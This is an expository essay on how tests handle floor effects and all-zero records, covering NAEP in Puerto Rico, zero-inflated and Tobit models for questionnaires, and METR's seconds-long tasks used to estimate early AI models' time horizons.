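For the 2005 test, NCES improved the translation and gave pupils ten more minutes for each of the two sections. Following a script, test administrators told pupils to move on if they didn't know an answer. About 150 principals and other school administrators attended workshops on encouraging participation. On questions that appeared in both years, the share of blank answers fell from 25% to 11% in fourth grade and from 18% to 9% in eighth. The average score per question, as a share of the maximum, rose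 only from 0.27 to 0.28 in both grades. Pupils attempted more questions but got most of the additional ones wrong. The share of pupils at or above the Basic level was 12% in fourth grade and 6% in eighth.

### Doubts about the scale

NCES was also concerned that results in Puerto Rico did not fit the expected curves for many questions. A question's curve shows the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability, and NCES had estimated it from the national sample. On some questions, nearly everyone in Puerto Rico failed except at the highest levels of ability, where there were few pupils. On others, pupils with more mathematical skill did no better than pupils with less. NCES calls this mismatch item misfit and lists three possible causes: different curricula, faulty translation, or a test that was too hard.

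To see how much the misfit mattered, NCES removed the problematic questions, about 30% of the total, and recalculated the averages. Puerto Rico's average rose by 1.9 to 3.4 points, depending on the grade and year, and the national average changed by no more than 0.3 points. Puerto Rico's rank among the jurisdictions stayed the same, so NCES concluded that it could report the original scores.

This check showed only that the worst questions did not cause the low average. The remaining 70% came from the same hard test, and removing questions cannot add information about weak pupils. Guessing may also explain why some questions performed badly. In fourth grade in 2003, 79% of the removed questions were multiple-choice, compared with 57% of those kept. In 2005 the figures were 92% and 56%. Pupils who guess have the same chance of being right whatever their ability, which produces a flat curve.

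The doubts proved justified when Puerto Rico took the test again in 2007. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets NAEP's policy, reports in *NAEP Assessment of Mathematics in Puerto Rico* that NCES could not produce stable estimates of change since 2005. NCES therefore published no scale scores for 2007 and reported only the average share of points earned per question, which was 26% in fourth grade and 25% in eighth, compared with 55% and 51% nationally.

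Education officials in Puerto Rico argued in a letter to the federal Department of Education that the translation and cultural differences might be lowering the scores, Education Week (2008) reported. A member of the Governing Board had suggested another possible reason to Education Week (2007). Local tests were mostly multiple-choice, he said, and many pupils may not have been prepared to show their work and explain their answers, as NAEP required.

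### Simpler questions in 2011

NAEP gave no full test in Puerto Rico in 2009, and a working group used the time for six studies of what had gone wrong. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Reporting and Dissemination Committee* (2012) summarizes them. One study found translation errors, but they were unrelated to how pupils had done on the questions. Another found no clear relationship between misfit and pupils' characteristics. A panel of 16 mathematics teachers said the curriculum standards of 2000 to 2006 had matched NAEP poorly. When researchers asked pupils to think aloud while solving problems, many used the wrong procedures and often guessed. Weak reading and unfamiliar mathematical terms may also have hindered them.

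The group had hoped to build an easier section from existing questions, but too few of them had worked properly in Puerto Rico to cover the topics that NAEP must test. So the group recommended writing new questions, called Knowledge and Skills Appropriate (KaSA). These would be based on the easier objectives in NAEP's existing mathematics framework, the document that sets out what the test covers.

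Pupils took the new questions in 2011. NAEP divides its questions into timed blocks, and each pupil's booklet contains two. NAEP's *Supporting Statement for Wave 2 Submittal for 2011* (2010) sets out three types of booklet for Puerto Rico: two KaSA blocks, two regular blocks, or one of each. A national sample took only booklets with two KaSA blocks or one of each, because other pupils across the country were already taking two regular blocks in the main test.

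With the two kinds of question together, NCES could calculate a scale score for Puerto Rico. The Governing Board decided to repeat the assessment in 2013 before publishing any results. About 4,600 fourth-graders and 5,200 eighth-graders took part that year. According to The Nation's Report Card's *NAEP Mathematics in Puerto Rico*, fourth-graders averaged 182 and eighth-graders 218 in both years, and 11% of fourth-graders and 5% of eighth-graders reached Basic in 2013.

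These averages are close to the 2005 averages of 183 and 218. NCES warns against comparing the two periods, so the match may be partly coincidence, but nothing suggests that the simpler questions inflated Puerto Rico's scores. They did reduce the margin of error enough for NCES to detect change. NCES's *Puerto Rico Mathematics Studies* lists seven rounds with the special sections from 2011 to 2024, all given in both Puerto Rico and the rest of the United States. Puerto Rico's results have been part of the main national report since 2015. Its fourth-grade average rose between 2022 and 2024, a change NCES would have struggled to distinguish from noise on the old test.

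### How linking works

The zero point of an ability scale is arbitrary, so an easy test and a hard test each produce their own scale. Linking puts both on one scale, usually by including some of the same items in each test. Suppose the items at difficulties 0 and 1 from the five-item test also appear in an easier test, where their difficulties are 3.1 and 3.9 in a separate analysis. They average 0.5 on the first scale and 3.5 on the second, so subtracting 3 from every difficulty on the easier test puts both tests on the first scale. An item at 0 on the easier test then moves to −3. If the two scales also use different units, the analyst has to stretch or shrink one as well as shift it. TIMSS links its successive rounds similarly, by carrying items over from one to the next.

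The mixed booklets in Puerto Rico already linked the easy and hard questions to some extent, since the same pupils answered both. But very weak pupils provide an imprecise link. Suppose a group with an ability of −3 takes two four-option multiple-choice items with difficulties of 0 and 1. The group would get the first right 28.6% of the time and the second 26.3%, almost entirely by guessing. It would take thousands of such pupils to establish which item is harder. A group with an ability of 0.5 would get the first right 72% of the time and the second 53%. Stronger pupils on the mainland therefore had to take the easy questions too. They can succeed on both kinds, so their answers can be used to estimate the difference in difficulty.

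Giving the new questions to both populations also lets analysts check for differential item functioning, which occurs when Puerto Rican and mainland pupils with the same overall ability have different chances of passing an item. For the 2003 test, NCES compared Puerto Rico with the nation, the District of Columbia, the Virgin Islands, American Samoa, and mainland pupils who identified themselves as Puerto Rican. The last comparison helps to separate the effects of culture from those of schooling and language. The items that failed these checks did not account for most of the misfit.

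Tyack and colleagues describe two methods TIMSS uses to check whether an item behaves differently in one country than it does internationally. The simpler one estimates the item's Rasch difficulty separately in every country, and reviewers examine the item if a country's estimate is more than 2 logits from the international average. The second compares the country's actual results with the item's international curve. Analysts square the gap at each level of ability, average the squares with more weight where there are more pupils, and take the square root. A value near zero means the international curve fits the country well. Reviewers want more than one kind of evidence before they delete a country's data for an item, and most of the few deletions in 2023 were due to translation problems.

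Neither method can detect a problem that makes every item harder by the same amount. In the first, TIMSS sets the average item difficulty within each country to zero. If a clumsy translation made every item one logit harder, the differences would cancel out and the country's pupils would seem weaker. The second method has much the same weakness, because it estimates the pupils' abilities from the same answers. Puerto Rico's officials complained partly about this kind of problem, so item-by-item checks can't fully resolve their complaint.

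### The five-item example with an easier item

Take the test taker who failed the five items at difficulties 0 to 4, and add an anchor item at −3, whose difficulty is known from linking. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later did something similar with very short tasks.) The results depend on the outcome:

| Record | Ability estimate | Standard error | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound |
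|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five failures | none | none | none | 1.28 |
| Five failures, anchor passed | −1.80 | 1.6 | −6.02 | 1.32 |
| Five failures, anchor failed | none | none | none | −0.75 |

If the model passes only the anchor item, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is −1.80 logits. At that ability, its chance of passing the anchor item is 0.77, and its chances on the other five items add up to 0.23. The test information is 0.386, so the standard error is 1.6 logits.

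The estimate is now finite instead of minus infinity, and the record limits ability from below as well as above, though both limits are loose. The upper bound rises slightly because it now depends on the probability of one success or fewer. The change is small because a test taker at 1.28 would pass the anchor item almost 99% of the time anyway. A single easy item still doesn't measure anyone well. Further items would be most informative near −1.80, and five of them there would cut the standard error roughly in half, to about 0.8.

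If the model also fails the anchor item, it still has an all-fail record and its ability can't be estimated. But the upper bound on its ability drops by two logits, to −0.75, because a test taker at 1.28 would fail such an easy item only 1.4% of the time. The evaluator can then add an even easier item.

Guessing weakens the example considerably. If the anchor item is multiple-choice with four options, someone with no skill passes it a quarter of the time. The estimate after a pass falls only to −2.03, but the lower bound disappears, because a pass is never improbable, however low the ability. The whole record is just 2.6 times as likely at −2.03 as for a test taker who knows nothing and guesses. An easy item at the bottom of a test is much more informative if it requires a written answer, and SCOPE notes that the assessments with acceptable floors tend to have more such questions.

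The estimate also depends on the difficulty assigned to the anchor item. Suppose the item is two logits harder for this test taker's population than the linking suggested, which is the size of difference at which TIMSS sends an item for review. With the anchor at −1, the estimate is −0.94. If the item is two logits easier instead, the same answers give an estimate of −2.75.

### Whether easier items test the same skill

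The main objection to easier items is that they may measure a different skill from the harder ones. Adding two-digit numbers and solving a multi-step problem with fractions are both mathematical skills, but it isn't obvious that they belong on the same scale. Item response theory assumes that they do. In the example, the item response model uses a pass at −3 to predict a 14% chance of passing the item at 0. This prediction has no basis if the two items require different skills.

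Critics of adding easier questions can point to changes in both programmes. The regular fourth-grade TIMSS test covered number, geometric shapes and measures, and data display. TIMSS Numeracy covered whole numbers, fractions and decimals, and shapes and measures, with no separate area for data display. Martin and colleagues themselves repeat a maxim of test designers: "If you want to measure change, do not change the measure." For Puerto Rico, the working group expected that NAEP would have to relax its rules on how much testing time each type of question gets.

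The designers' first answer was to base the new questions on the existing framework. The Governing Board says the KaSA items measure less complex skills that the framework already called for, so in principle NAEP was always meant to test these skills but had included too few questions on them. This is a reasonable defence of the content, but it doesn't show that the easy and hard questions rank pupils in the same way.

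The mixed NAEP booklets help analysts check whether the easy and regular questions measure the same skill, because they show whether pupils who do well on the easy block also tend to do well on the regular one. Mainland pupils are more useful for this, since few in Puerto Rico got enough of the regular questions right to show any pattern. In TIMSS, five countries assigned pupils at random to the easier or the regular test, and average scores were no higher on the easier one. Those scores would probably have been higher if the easier test had measured a skill that those countries happened to teach well. But averages can agree even if the two tests rank individual pupils differently, so this supports using the easier test to compare countries more than to compare pupils.

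The objection weakens the estimate more than the upper limit. If the anchor item measured an unrelated skill, we would have to discard the estimate of −1.80 and the lower bound, but the five failures would still put the test taker's ability on the original items below 1.28.

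## How symptom questionnaires separate two kinds of zero

Adding an easier question assumes that every test taker has a place on the scale. Psychiatrists often can't assume this about people who fill in their questionnaires. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, with answers from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Magnus and Liu (2018), in *A Zero-Inflated Box-Cox Normal Unipolar Item Response Model*, analyzed the answers of 4,925 people in a US health survey. Of these, 1,741 (about 35%) answered 0 to all nine questions. Here θ is the severity of depression and reporting a symptom counts as success, so nine zeros make an all-fail record.

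Some people who score zero on a depression questionnaire may have no depression at all. Others may have a little that the questionnaire misses, for example because "not at all" seems closer to the truth than "several days". A zero is structural if the trait doesn't apply to the person, and a milder question wouldn't change it. It is ordinary if the person has a low level of the trait. Data are zero-inflated when they contain more zeros than a standard distribution predicts. *Estimating marginal effects with zero-inflated models* (Li, Kwok and Lawrence, 2026) attributes the extra zeros to a mixture of different kinds of people.

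### The mixture formula

Wall, Park and Moustaki (2015), in *IRT modeling in the presence of zero-inflation*, built this mixture into item response theory and applied it to the criteria for alcohol use disorder. People who never drink cannot show symptoms of dependence on alcohol, so their answers carry no information about how severe each symptom is. The model assumes that a share π of the population gives structural zeros and that everyone else has some severity θ, which follows a distribution f(θ). The chance of an all-zero record is then

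P(all zeros) = π + (1 − π) × ∫ L(θ) f(θ) dθ

Here L(θ) is the likelihood of failing everything, as before, and the integral averages it over the people who are on the scale. Any record u with at least one symptom can come only from those people:

P(u) = (1 − π) × ∫ P(u | θ) f(θ) dθ

Software estimates π, the slopes and the difficulties together by maximum likelihood. The slopes and difficulties depend mostly on the records that contain symptoms. Those estimates and the assumed shape of f(θ) imply how many people on the scale should report no symptoms. If the data contain more all-zero records than that, the model assigns the surplus to the structural group.

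Magnus and Liu estimate that 9.5% of PHQ-9 respondents, or 468 people, are structural zeros. Under their model, 1,273 of the other 4,457 people (29%) would also report no symptoms. So about 27% of the all-zero records are structural, and the other 73% come from people with some depression that the questionnaire did not detect.

Magnus and Liu also put severity on a scale that starts at zero, where zero means no depression. This is compatible with the earlier point that an ability scale has no natural zero, because their scale is the exponential of the usual one and the two fit the data equally well. They can't justify the choice from the data, so they justify it by what depression is.

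### Flatter slopes and less information

Leaving out the structural group makes the items look better than they are. A single bell curve doesn't easily produce a large cluster of people who answer zero to everything. Steeper slopes make such a cluster more likely, because they make a person's answers agree more closely across items. When Magnus and Liu added the structural group, the slopes fell by up to 11%. The slope for the energy question, for example, fell from 2.02 to 1.80.

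Adding the structural group improved the model's fit only modestly for a sample of nearly 5,000 people. Statisticians compare models with measures such as AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. Lower values are better. The added group lowered AIC from 51,359 to 51,350 and BIC from 51,593 to 51,591.

Reise, Rodriguez and colleagues (2017), in *Alternative Approaches to Addressing Non-Normal Distributions in the Application of IRT Models*, found a larger effect using an adapted version of Wall and colleagues' code. They fitted the model to 1,498 adults' answers to 29 questions about anger. The average slope fell from 2.63 to 1.94. With these flatter slopes, the test provided about half as much information as under the standard model. The ranking of people barely changed, with a correlation of 0.994 between the two sets of scores.

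In the anger data, 6.0% of people scored zero and the model put 5.5% in the structural group, so about nine in ten zeros were structural. In the depression data, about one in four were. Part of the difference probably comes from test length. Someone who gets slightly angry now and then can easily answer "never" to a few questions, but is unlikely to do so 29 times. A zero on a long test is therefore better evidence of a structural cause, provided the model describes the people on the scale correctly. Reise and colleagues doubt that a group with no anger makes sense, and point out that the model assumes a normal distribution for everyone else. If the real distribution is skewed, the estimates may be biased.

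All-zero records can also mislead researchers about how many traits a questionnaire measures. In *Assessing dimensionality in dichotomous items when many subjects have all-zero responses*, Christensen, Wall and Moustaki (2022) found that a set of questions about social anxiety had one, two, three or more underlying factors, depending on the method.

### Structural zeros on single items

Wall and colleagues' model has only one kind of structural zero, which covers the whole questionnaire. In Magnus and Liu's version, anyone who reports a single symptom counts as being on the scale for all nine. This is a strong assumption when the symptoms differ greatly in severity. On the PHQ-9, a person has an even chance of reporting low energy at a severity of 0.94, but severity must reach 9.22 before they have an even chance of reporting thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Someone who is often tired may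 never have had such thoughts, for reasons that have little to do with the severity of their depression.

Magnus and Garnier-Villarreal (2022), in *A multidimensional zero-inflated graded response model for ordinal symptom data*, therefore replaced the single structural group. As *Matching IRT Models to Patient-Reported Outcomes Constructs* describes it, their model gives each person a position on two correlated traits, one of which is susceptibility to the condition. The other is severity. For a single item, the idea is

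P(zero) = (1 − s) + s × P(zero | θ)

where s is the chance that the symptom applies to this person at all, and rises with susceptibility. A person can then have a structural zero on one item and an ordinary zero on another. The disadvantage is that the model has to estimate two traits from the same answers, and someone with nothing but zeros provides little information about either.

### The Tobit model

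The Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin published in 1958, treats every score at the limit as an ordinary one. It assumes that each person has a true score y*, normally distributed around a predicted mean μ with standard deviation σ. The test records y* if it lies above the floor c, and records c otherwise. The log-likelihood is

ln L = Σ ln[φ((y − μ) / σ) / σ] + Σ ln Φ((c − μ) / σ)

The first sum covers scores above the floor and uses the normal density φ. The second covers scores at the floor and uses Φ, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A person at the floor contributes the probability of being anywhere below it, so the analyst does not have to choose a number for that person.

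An item response model without a structural group treats an all-zero record in much the same way, except that its limit is gradual. If L(θ) dropped from 1 to 0 at a single point c, its average over a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ would be exactly Φ((c − μ) / σ). *A continuous item response model using a censored normal distribution* applies the Tobit approach to the individual items of a test.

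Treating floor scores as exact distorts simple statistics. If a trait has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the test records the lowest fifth of people at the floor, the recorded scores have a mean of 0.11 and a variance of 0.69. Leaving those people out is worse, because the mean rises to 0.35.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, measured how much ceiling effects distort the analysis of data collected over time. They simulated 200 people on five occasions, with scores rising in a straight line by 5.00 points on average, and repeated this 500 times. They then capped the scores at 13, which affected fewer than 1% of people on the first occasion and 43% on the last. On the capped data, an ordinary growth model estimated the rise as 4.16. It also found a correlation of −0.60 between people's starting level and their improvement,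 though the true correlation was zero. A standard test chose the correct straight-line model in 95.4% of the uncapped data sets and in none of the capped ones. Deleting the people at the limit, or treating their scores as missing, still gave biased results, but a Tobit version of the growth model performed very well.

These were ceilings, but reversing the signs and the order of the occasions turns them into floors. A group that starts near a floor and improves steadily would appear to gain 4.16 points instead of 5.00, slowly at first and faster later. A series of AI models that starts with scores of zero could show the same false acceleration.

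Wang and colleagues distinguish a floor score, which stands in for some unknown lower value, from a valid zero, such as the number of drinks a non-drinker had. The Tobit model treats every zero as a floor score, so it would be wrong for people who never drink. The zero-inflated model estimates how the zeros split between the two kinds. Either model can be badly wrong if its assumption is wrong.

### Why one all-zero record stays ambiguous

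Neither model can tell which kind of zero a particular person has. Suppose that 20% of test takers give structural zeros and that an ordinary test taker has a 30% chance of failing everything. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an all-fail record is structural:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.45

The all-fail record raises the chance from 20% to 45%. If an ordinary test taker had only a 10% chance of failing everything, it would rise to 71%. A second, independent all-fail record would raise the 45% to 74% only if every ordinary test taker had the same 30% chance of failing everything each time, but some are so weak that they nearly always do.

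Magnus and Liu faced this problem when they tried to score individuals. Assigning each person to the likelier group would have put all 1,741 in the group with some depression, since each had only a 27% chance of being in the other. Picking 27% of them at random and giving them a score of 0 would get the proportions right across the population but would be useless to a clinician. They settled on a weighted average of 0 for the structural group and 0.45 for the others. Everyone with nine zeros therefore gets 0.33, which is a reasonable best guess but matches neither group's score.

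The calculation also assumes that we know the structural share is 20%. In this example 44% of test takers fail everything, but the figure would also be 44% if the structural share were 30% and ordinary test takers failed everything 20% of the time. The same record would then have a 68% chance of being structural. One test taker's results can't distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so requires results from many test takers, including some who succeed on something, and an assumption about how ability is distributed.

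Even then the data may not settle the matter. The table gives the expected results of 1,000 people on the five-item test under two explanations:

| Items passed | 20% structural zeros, other abilities normal (mean 0, SD 1) | No structural zeros, abilities normal (mean −0.55, SD 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 467 | 463 |
| 1 | 299 | 313 |
| 2 | 168 | 152 |
| 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

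Telling the two explanations apart reliably would take well over 2,000 test takers, even though an all-fail record has a 43% chance of being structural under one and no chance under the other. An analyst who is sure that abilities are normal with a standard deviation of 1 would infer a structural group from the zeros, but a wider spread of abilities could explain them without one.

### Formatting, broken tools and refusals

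Researchers have used the same approach on tests of ability. *Testing for Item Level Disparities Using Zero-Inflation Models in NAFS* fitted a zero-inflated model to sixth-graders' results in mathematical operations, and found that including a separate group of zeros improved the fit. Such a group is harder to interpret in mathematics, since every sixth-grader presumably has some mathematical ability. The zeros may come from pupils who didn't try or misunderstood the instructions.

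Structural zeros in AI tests are usually of this kind. A model may know the answer but write it in a form the grader can't read. A broken tool may prevent it from starting, as on the Terminal-Bench task where all 18 attempts crashed. Or the model may refuse the task, so its score reflects its training to refuse instead of its skill. In each case, the model would score zero at any level of the ability the test is meant to measure.

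GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with four options each, so random guessing gets 25%. Two older models, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, averaged 15%, and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects AI benchmarks, attributes these low scores to formatting. A model gets no points for a question unless it gives its answer as the word "Answer", a colon and a letter.

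We can estimate how often this happened from the guessing rate. If a model's properly formatted answers were right at least 25% of the time, a score of 15% means that at most 60% of its answers were properly formatted, so at least 40% of its results were structural zeros. For the model that scored 13%, at least 48% were structural zeros. If the models did better than guessing on their properly formatted answers, the share of structural zeros was even higher.

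Guessing usually hides a floor effect, as it did in the TIMSS results, but here it exposed a fault in the scoring. A benchmark that requires written answers has no such warning sign, because a model would score 0% whether it knew nothing or had every answer marked wrong because of formatting.

Formatting failures also fit the item-by-item model better than the model with a single structural group. These AI models got the format right on some questions and wrong on others, and the tendency to follow instructions differs between AI models, much as susceptibility differs between people. This tendency is probably related to ability too, since stronger AI models tend to follow instructions better. Whether a formatting failure is structural also depends on what the test is for, since following the format is part of the skill for a company that needs answers its software can read.

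Fitting either mixture model to a benchmark would rarely work, because a leaderboard may list only a few dozen models, and they aren't a random sample from a population. But evaluators can look at how each zero came about, which Magnus and Liu could not do. Epoch AI publishes logs of most of the evaluations it runs itself, with the model's full output and how each answer was scored. An evaluator can read the failed answers, fix any fault in the grader or the tool, and run the items again. If the model then passes some of them, its earlier zeros were at least partly structural.

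### When the limit depends on ability

The Tobit model also assumes that the limit is independent of the person's true score once the predicted mean is known. This is reasonable for a laboratory instrument, whose sensitivity doesn't depend on the sample it tests. When the limit does depend on the quantity being measured, the censoring is called informative. Hard AI benchmarks often have this problem because their developers test candidate items on current models and keep the ones the models fail.

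Suppose a model with an ability of 0 attempts 100 candidate items, all with a difficulty of 0. It passes about 50. The author discards those and publishes the other 50 with the model's results, so the published record shows only failures. By the usual calculation, 50 failures at difficulty 0 give an upper bound of −2.78, almost three logits below the model's true ability. The calculation is wrong because the author kept only items that the model had failed. A model of any ability would have failed every item kept this way, so those failures give no information about its ability.

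There are two simple remedies. The author can also report the 50 passes, so that the full record gives the correct estimate of 0. Or the author can run the model again on the published items and count only the new attempts, in which this model would pass about half. In practice, candidate items differ in difficulty and the ones that survive are harder on average, so the model would pass fewer, though some of its original failures would still be bad luck. Models that played no part in the selection don't have this disadvantage, so a comparison that reuses the trial results is biased in their favor.

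Olympic weightlifting has a similar problem. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) analyzes it using 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes. Each lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts and announces the weight before every attempt. The chance of success depends on the gap between the heaviest weight the lifter could lift that day and the weight on the bar. With both on a logarithmic scale, this is a Rasch model in which the difficulties are known. But the lifters choose the difficulties, and they know more about their strength than the results show.

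After a successful first attempt, lifters who added between two and ten kilograms succeeded at their second 58% to 69% of the time, with no trend by weight added. This is probably because lifters with more in reserve add more. An analyst who treated the weights as fixed in advance would conclude that a few extra kilograms make little difference.

Leonelli explains that in an adaptive test, the choice of items depends only on answers that stay in the data, so the ordinary likelihood remains valid. It stops being valid when the choice depends on ability in a way the recorded answers don't capture. Leonelli therefore models the choice of weight as well, and treats each announced weight as a measurement of the lifter's strength. This matters for all-fail records, which made up 4% of men's results in the snatch and 5% in the clean and jerk. A lifter who misses three times at 180 kilograms probably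 isn't weak, because lifters typically start about 3% to 4% below what they can lift.

A benchmark author's choice of items is weaker evidence of how far a model's ability falls below them than a lifter's choice of weight is of how far the lifter fell short. Lifters want to succeed, so they choose weights near their limit. An author who wants a benchmark to stay unsolved may choose items far beyond any current model.

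Modeling the choice was not enough even in weightlifting, because the competition data could not show how much a lifter's performance varies from one attempt to the next. When Leonelli let the model estimate this variation freely, it put first attempts 17% below what lifters could manage and set no upper limit on the men's snatch. Leonelli therefore fixed the variation at 2%, based on studies that tested people's maximum strength repeatedly. Attempts at much lighter weights would have shown how quickly the success rate falls as the bar gets heavier. Lifters almost never make such attempts in competition, but AI evaluators can run easy tasks whenever they like.

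## How METR wrote seconds-long tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3

METR wanted to know how fast AI models were improving at software work, so it had to put models from 2019 and 2025 on the same scale. Its existing tasks took a skilled person from about a minute to about 30 hours, which made them too hard for the oldest models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, failed all of them. METR therefore wrote 66 more tasks that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks and the results.

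### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

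Kwa and colleagues estimate the horizon with a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. This is the two-parameter logistic model with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that METR gets the difficulties by timing people instead of estimating them from the AI results, and gives each model, rather than each item, its own slope.

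The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and a ratio of five corresponds to a slope β of 0.86.

On this scale, tasks of 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55 minutes have the five-item test's difficulties of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in log minutes. If the slope is 1, a model that fails each task once has an upper bound of 1.28 on its ability, or 3.6 minutes. Its maximum-likelihood estimate is minus infinity, which means a horizon of zero. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so METR couldn't plot such a model on its graph or include it in a trend line.

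The anchor item at −3 becomes a three-second task. If the model passes it, the estimated horizon is 10 seconds, with 95% limits of 0.15 seconds and 3.7 minutes. If the model fails it, the upper bound falls to 28 seconds.

Fitting a separate slope for each model makes a record of only failures even less informative, because with a steep enough curve, any horizon shorter than the shortest task fits the failures almost perfectly.

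The pseudonymous blogger abstractapplic ran into this problem while reanalyzing METR's data without the seconds-long tasks in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025). GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had no successes left, so their horizons were undefined. When abstractapplic ignored the software's warnings, the trend line showed AI that can do month-long tasks arriving in mid-2024, which had already passed. The software had presumably given the old models absurdly short horizons, which made progress look much too fast.

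Discarding the undefined results causes a different error. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) applied METR's method to 50 mathematical programming puzzles. To get margins of error, they randomly resampled each model's puzzles 1,000 times, refitted the curve each time, and dropped any resample that gave no finite estimate. This truncation could matter for a weak model. If a model had passed only 2 of the 50 puzzles, about 13% of the resamples would contain neither of them. The lower end of the model's 90% interval should then be zero, but dropping those resamples would raise it.

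### Software Atomic Actions

METR calls the new tasks Software Atomic Actions, or SWAA. There are five families: choosing a file, deciding which team should investigate an alert, deciding how to handle a request, completing a word of code, and simple arithmetic. In one item, the task is to pick which of four files probably contains a password: credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py or launcher_win.exe.

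Easy benchmarks already existed, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but Kwa and colleagues wanted to test the small steps that people take during longer software tasks. In January 2026, Kwa conceded that SWAA was lower in quality than some of those benchmarks (METR, 2026).

An author who knows what GPT-2 can do could easily write a test that gives it any score. To prevent this, METR's staff prepared a first set of 71 tasks without running any model on them, and worked out the prompt on separate practice tasks. They then removed the five tasks that more than one person had failed. Because they used people's results to select tasks, and not the models', they avoided the bias that comes from keeping items that models fail. Anthropic's model Claude wrote many of the tasks, as Kwa mentioned in a reply to abstractapplic. That is a reason to worry about the tasks' quality and variety,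 but less of a reason to expect them to favor GPT-2.

METR's usual set-up for timing people adds seconds or even tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much for a two-second task. For SWAA, METR instead timed its own employees with a purpose-built web app. The timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. They had only one try at each multiple-choice question, to prevent guessing, but could retry or skip the fill-in questions. METR collected four timings for each multiple-choice task and three for each of the others, and took the geometric mean of the successful ones.

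### GPT-2's horizon of two seconds

METR combined SWAA with two sets of longer tasks. HCAST provided 97 software tasks of between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench provided seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Most models made about eight attempts at each task. The average success rates show how little the short and long tasks overlapped:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
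|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run | not run |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

(OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest models still available.)

METR entered zeros for GPT-2 on the long tasks without running them, because GPT-2 could not take in enough text at once to work with the agent software, which lets a model run commands. Entering zeros for tasks that nobody ran can make an upper bound too low, but it was reasonable here because GPT-3, a much more capable model, attempted the long tasks and scored zero. Kwa and colleagues also report that removing GPT-2's zeros has a negligible effect on the results.

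The curve predicts GPT-2's failures on longer tasks. With a horizon of two seconds and a slope of 0.86, a model would pass a one-minute task 5% of the time, a five-minute task 1.3% of the time and a one-hour task 0.2% of the time. Because failures on such tasks are almost certain, they add little information about the model's horizon. GPT-2's two-second horizon therefore comes almost entirely from its 40% success rate on SWAA.

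Formatting errors may also partly explain GPT-3's zeros on the long tasks. The agent software required commands in a particular format, and in one run GPT-3 kept getting it wrong even after a reminder. As with the badly formatted answers on GPQA Diamond, such errors would cause failure however easy the task was. GPT-3 probably couldn't have done most of the long tasks in any format, but its zeros alone don't show that.

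Three of the five SWAA families are multiple-choice, and METR's curve doesn't correct for guessing. Guessing alone would score at most 25%, so it can't explain GPT-2's score. In the worst case, if every task had been multiple-choice with four options, a score of 40% would mean that GPT-2 knew only 20% of the answers and guessed the rest. With a slope of 0.86, that would shorten its horizon by a factor of about three, to 0.6 seconds. The true correction is smaller because it doesn't apply to the fill-in questions. Kwa and colleagues say that guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change the paper's results.

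A mistake in METR's calculations had the opposite effect. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, as Alexander Barry explains in a note for METR (2026). This made the curves slightly too flat and tended to lower the horizons of weak models, so GPT-2's two seconds may be a little too short.

Kwa argued in METR's January note that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the trend is much the same. A rough check mostly supports him. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, in April 2025. A line through those two models alone would give a doubling time of 165 days if GPT-2's horizon were 0.5 seconds and 203 days if it were 3 seconds. METR's trend line uses 12 models, so GPT-2 has less influence on it. A sixfold range is good enough for measuring the pace of progress, but it is very loose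 as a measurement of GPT-2 itself.

### The jump between seconds and minutes

SWAA tasks mostly take between 2 and 15 seconds, and HCAST tasks mostly take more than 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits their ability to measure horizons within it. The clearest case is GPT-3.5, which passed 95% of the SWAA tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks. Its horizon probably lies in the gap, where METR had almost no tasks. The logistic curve still gives an estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

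METR also reports that success rates drop abruptly between the SWAA and HCAST tasks, with models doing noticeably worse on HCAST than the curve through the SWAA tasks would suggest. Different timing methods don't explain the drop. METR reviewed recordings of people working on longer tasks and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Subtracting that time would make the HCAST tasks shorter and the drop in success steeper.

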